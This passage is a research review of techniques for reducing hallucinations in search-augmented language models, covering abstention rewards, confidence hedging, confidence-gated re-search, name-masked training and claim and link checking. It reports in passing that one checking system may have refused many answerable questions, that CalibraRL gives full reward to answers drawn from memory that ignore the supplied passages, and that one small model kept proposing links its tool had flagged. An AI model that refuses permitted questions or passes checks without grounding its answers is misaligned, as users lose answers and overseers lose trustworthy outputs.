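Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, adjust both rewards. During training, the model receives a question with five Wikipedia passages and generates 32 responses. Software compares each one with the reference answers. A response that gives an answer earns

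answer reward = 2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so 2y − 1 is +1 or −1. The model's confidence, c, is the average probability it gave the tokens in its answer. The last term is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score, weighted by 0.5. This penalty is largest when the model is wrong and confident.

A response that declines earns

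declining reward = 0.5 × (2q − 1)

where q is the probability that the model would be right less than half the time if it answered this question. The software estimates q from the other responses to the same question. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the C right and W wrong answers. The result is a Beta(1 + C, 1 + W) distribution, and q is the share of it below 50%.

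| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | +0.995 |
| Right, 50% confident | +0.875 |
| Declined, when other tries gave 1 right and 3 wrong answers | +0.31 |
| Declined, when other tries gave 3 right and 1 wrong answer | −0.31 |
| Wrong, 50% confident | −1.125 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | −1.405 |

Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards for that question more likely, and the others less likely. Suppose a model is always 90% confident on a question but right only half the time. Answering earns it about −0.2 on average and declining earns about 0, so it should learn to decline. Under TruthRL's rewards, both options would earn the same on average. But if all 32 responses decline, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question, even if it could have answered correctly.

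The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, calculated from the published scores. Every version received the same passages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt asks it to decline if unsure | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% | 57% |
| Reward for right answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% | 51% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 37% |
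| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 31% |

CalibraRL gave two thirds fewer wrong answers than the untrained model and only one fewer right answer per hundred questions. It gave 23 fewer right answers per hundred than the model that always answers. It declined about 14 more questions per hundred than TruthRL, and roughly half of the answers it gave up were right. CalibraRL and TruthRL therefore have almost the same net score, and CalibraRL is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

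The result is clearer for the other model, Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three sets of questions, it gave more right answers with CalibraRL than with TruthRL (40.0% against 38.3%) and fewer wrong ones (19.2% against 22.9%).

Either new term alone provides most of the benefit. Llama's rate of wrong answers averaged 20.3% under TruthRL, 16.1% with only the confidence term, 15.6% with only the adjusted reward for declining, and 14.2% with both.

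CalibraRL adds no computation when the finished model answers a question, but training requires generating 32 responses per question. The training also doesn't always transfer to other datasets. After training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama gave more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. Answers were limited to 16 tokens, so the experiment didn't test whether the method would help with a report. The reward depends only on whether an answer is right, so a model gets the full reward for a correct answer even if it ignores the passages and answers from memory. CalibraRL can therefore make answers more accurate without making them better supported.

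Related work suggests that the approach may suit larger models and search agents. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for declining that is higher on questions the agent usually gets wrong and is lowered if the agent starts to decline too much.

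### Wording that matches confidence

A model with 60% confidence in an answer could give it with a hedge instead of declining. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers respond to the hedge "I am not sure" in a model's answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that chooses the hedge and retrieves hedging phrases rather than evidence.

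The system has the model answer a question 20 times, groups the answers by meaning and keeps one from the largest group. In the version that worked best, the size of that group sets the confidence, so 14 matching answers out of 20 give 70%. The system then corrects this figure with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known:

μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

μ is the original confidence and μ′ is the corrected one. The logit function turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. Fitting sets w and b. If answers with 70% agreement are right only half the time, the formula should turn 70% into about 50%.

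Next, the system looks up five phrases that convey roughly that level of confidence, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer. "Haruki Murakami won" might become "Haruki Murakami may have won". This doesn't make the claim more accurate, but the answer no longer states an error with confidence.

Yeh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. The gap between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right shrank by 50% on multiple-choice questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions about common misconceptions. Simply telling a model to hedge worked less well.

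Three small models, not people, rated how confident each answer sounded. The same models had also rated the phrases on the list, so the system chose phrases based on its graders' own ratings. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones, but people might still react differently to the rewritten answers.

Better calibration also doesn't necessarily help anyone find the errors. The correction formula normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so the corrected scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the original scores did.

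The method requires generating 20 answers and a rewrite for every question. Only the reading comprehension test gave the model a text, so there is little evidence on how well the method works with search. Agreement between answers could be particularly misleading with search. If the prompt contains the hoax page about Murakami, all 20 answers might name him, and the system would remove the hedge.

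### Deciding when to search again

Low confidence can also prompt another search. A simple rule is to answer if confidence is at least 70% and search again otherwise. But if the model is overconfident, the rule will let through many errors that another search might have fixed.

Correcting the confidence figure should help, but the effect would be hard to isolate in a live test, because two versions of a system would soon search at different times, read different pages and write different answers. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) avoids this problem by recording all the answers first. For each question, the model answered with no evidence and again after each of three fixed batches of passages, stating its confidence every time. The batches mixed passages that supported the right answer with distracting ones.

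Chhikara then replayed the same recordings twice, once with the model's stated confidence and once with a corrected figure. The rule could stop at any point, using only the recording up to then. If confidence was still below 70% after the third batch, the system gave no answer. Since the answers and passages were identical in both replays, only the confidence figures could cause a difference.

The table shows results for the multi-step questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published figures.

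| Model and questions | Right: stated → corrected | Wrong: stated → corrected | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1% → 46.3% | 57.9% → 9.4% | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.7% → 78.7% | 28.9% → 9.8% | 0.44 → 1.43 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9% → 75.9% | 39.0% → 19.1% | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9% → 3.3% | 83.8% → 4.0% | 0.26 → 2.92 |
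| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 45.6% → 28.9% | 45.8% → 7.1% | 1.16 → 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 41.7% → 38.8% | 53.7% → 26.5% | 1.10 → 2.14 |

The correction cut wrong answers by at least half in every case. On HotpotQA, it also raised the number of right answers, because the extra searches fixed many mistakes. But on the harder MuSiQue questions, all three models gave fewer right answers. Mistral left 93% of those questions unanswered after using almost all of its searches.

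Part of the problem is that Chhikara fitted the correction to answers given without evidence. For those answers, it reduced calibration error from between 26 and 44 points to about 2. After three batches of passages, the models were more accurate and the same correction lowered their confidence too far. Calibration error was higher with the correction than without it for all three models.

Confidence in the current answer also doesn't show whether another search would help. On average, a new batch of evidence turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and did the reverse 3.6% of the time, so reading more was usually worthwhile. When GPT-OSS-120B always read all three batches on HotpotQA, 89.3% of its answers were right and 10.7% were wrong. The corrected rule gave about as many wrong answers and 11 percentage points fewer right ones, but needed less than half as many searches.

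These models are much larger than those in the CalibraRL tests, but the questions still had short answers. The fixed batches were also designed to contain the supporting passages. A live search may never find them, and searching again would then take just as much work and help less.

### Weakening the memory for facts

A model can receive the right page and still answer from what it learned in training. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent this by replacing names in the training text with labels. "Jon Fosse was born in Haugesund" would become something like "PERSON74 was born in GPE12", where GPE covers countries, cities and states. Labels stay the same within a document but not across documents, so the model can learn how such sentences work without learning where Fosse was born. When someone asks a question, software masks the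 names in the question and the source passages, then restores the names in the answer.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same text with and without names, then tuned both on each task. The table shows one pair with 1.7 billion parameters. The answer score measures how closely an answer matches the reference.

| Test | Ordinary model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions with retrieved passages: answer score | 35.7 | 44.9 |
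| Natural Questions with retrieved passages: declined | 11% | 19% |
| Natural Questions with a search tool: unsupported answers | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA with a search tool: unsupported answers | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| Closed-book questions from SQuAD: correct | 24.7% | 1.1% |

The masked model declined to answer more often than the ordinary model but still scored higher, so declining doesn't fully explain its lower rate of unsupported answers. It also used the search tool more, on 56% of Natural Questions compared with 41% for the ordinary model.

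When the search missed the right passage, the masked model still scored 62.7, compared with 54.3 for the ordinary model. This is hard to explain, because a model with almost no stored knowledge shouldn't do so well without the evidence. The score may come from a true-or-false task, where guesses are often right, or other passages may have contained enough clues.

This method removes nearly all of the model's factual memory, and the developer has to train the model from scratch. Continuing to train an ordinary model on masked text takes less compute. This achieved most of the improvement on questions with supplied text, while closed-book accuracy fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

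Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their models may do worse when a search fails. The models should also have little defence against a false page, because they have no remembered facts to compare it with. The largest model in these experiments had 3 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 20 billion tokens. Frontier models train on trillions, so it is unclear whether masking would have the same effect on them or weaken their other abilities.

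### Checking the draft

Developers can also leave the model alone and check what it writes. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, built a system of this kind around Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The model answers from memory and splits its answer into claims. If a check gives the claims a high enough score, the system returns the answer without searching.
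2. Otherwise, it identifies the subject and searches a list of trusted sites for that subject. It searches the wider web only if this fails.
3. It discards retrieved documents that don't seem relevant.
4. The model writes a new answer from the rest, and the system checks each claim against them. If too few claims have support, it tries the next search or apologises.

Another model, Gemma 3 27B, rated the full system's answers better than Llama's answers from memory on 84% of questions about who held a post at a given time, and on 50% of general questions. The 84% figure excludes 64 of the 150 questions about posts, because the search service's quota ran out. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. Llama's answers from memory used no search, so ordinary RAG with one search might have beaten them nearly as often.

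Haque and colleagues report that, after the system had finished checking, the retrieved documents supported between 78.8% and 86.4% of claims, leaving roughly one in five to one in seven unsupported. These figures exclude a set of questions about global statistics, where the documents supported 66.9% of claims. The researchers attribute the lower figure to small differences in units and dates.

The system also accepted false premises. When a question assumed that the footballer Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup, the system found pages about his 2022 win, which was his first, and treated them as confirmation. Checking claims one at a time can easily miss this kind of error because the pages do report that he won. Haque and colleagues propose a separate check of the question before any search.

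They count about 14 such failures among the 65 answers that lost to the plain model. The true number is probably higher, because the judge could have called it a tie when both systems accepted a false premise.

It isn't clear how many good answers the checks prevent. On FreshQA, Haque and colleagues count 116 of 150 answers as correct denials, but they also report that only 39% of the questions, or about 59, had a false or unresolved premise. The system may therefore have refused many questions that it should have answered. They report no times or prices, though a difficult question can require two searches and several rounds of checking.

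A narrower check has reduced broken links in answers from commercial models. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and looks for old copies in a web archive. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were invented, which is higher than the 0.6% reported as broken, even though invented links are supposed to be a subset of broken ones.

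The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it, but most of those links worked in a real browser. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. The test also covers only whether a page exists, not whether it supports the claim.

### What each method can fix

The methods act at different points between the search and the finished answer, so a good result for one says little about the others.

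| Method | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalibraRL | The model guesses when the passages don't lead it to a right answer | Many more refusals | 8 billion parameters |
| Linguistic calibration | The answer sounds surer than it should | 20 answers and a rewrite per question | 31 billion |
| Confidence-gated retrieval | The system stops searching too early | One to three extra searches, more unanswered questions | 235 billion |
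| Knowledgeless models | The model answers from training instead of the page | New training, almost no closed-book knowledge | 3 billion |
| Multi-stage checking | The draft contains claims that the pages don't support | Repeated searches and checks | 8 billion |
| Link checking | The cited page doesn't exist | Extra tool calls | Commercial models |

None of these methods deals well with false pages. Haque and colleagues' system searches trusted sites first, which should help, but it falls back on the open web. Its later checks test only whether the pages support the claims, so a hoax could pass all of them. The other methods mostly accept the retrieved text without checking whether it is true.

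Little of this work examines citations attached to the wrong claim, since most of these experiments use answers of a few words without citations. Systems that choose quotations before writing an answer address this problem more directly, though the model can still misread what it quotes.

Some of the methods could work together. A system might search again when its confidence is low, check the new draft, and hedge or decline if doubts remain. But each step could interfere with the next. Chhikara's correction stopped working once the model had read enough passages, and a hedge based on old confidence figures could fail in the same way.

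### Evidence from frontier systems

Commercial models have improved, but their developers rarely publish tests that isolate one method. OpenAI reports that in ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 22.0% of o3's. For the faster models that don't reason at length, the rate fell from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for gpt-5-main. OpenAI changed many things between these models, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding honesty, better use of search or greater knowledge.

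Anthropic reported in June 2026 that hallucination was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6. This too compares whole models. Newer models aren't always more cautious, as Claude Mythos 5.1 showed on closed-book questions.

Better tests of long answers would help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no benchmark that follows a claim from its citation to the cited passage and the reliability of the source. A developer who combined several methods would have to measure each step separately, and could easily miss a change that helps one step but harms another. For example, masked training could improve a model's scores for reading a page but make the model easier to mislead with a false page.
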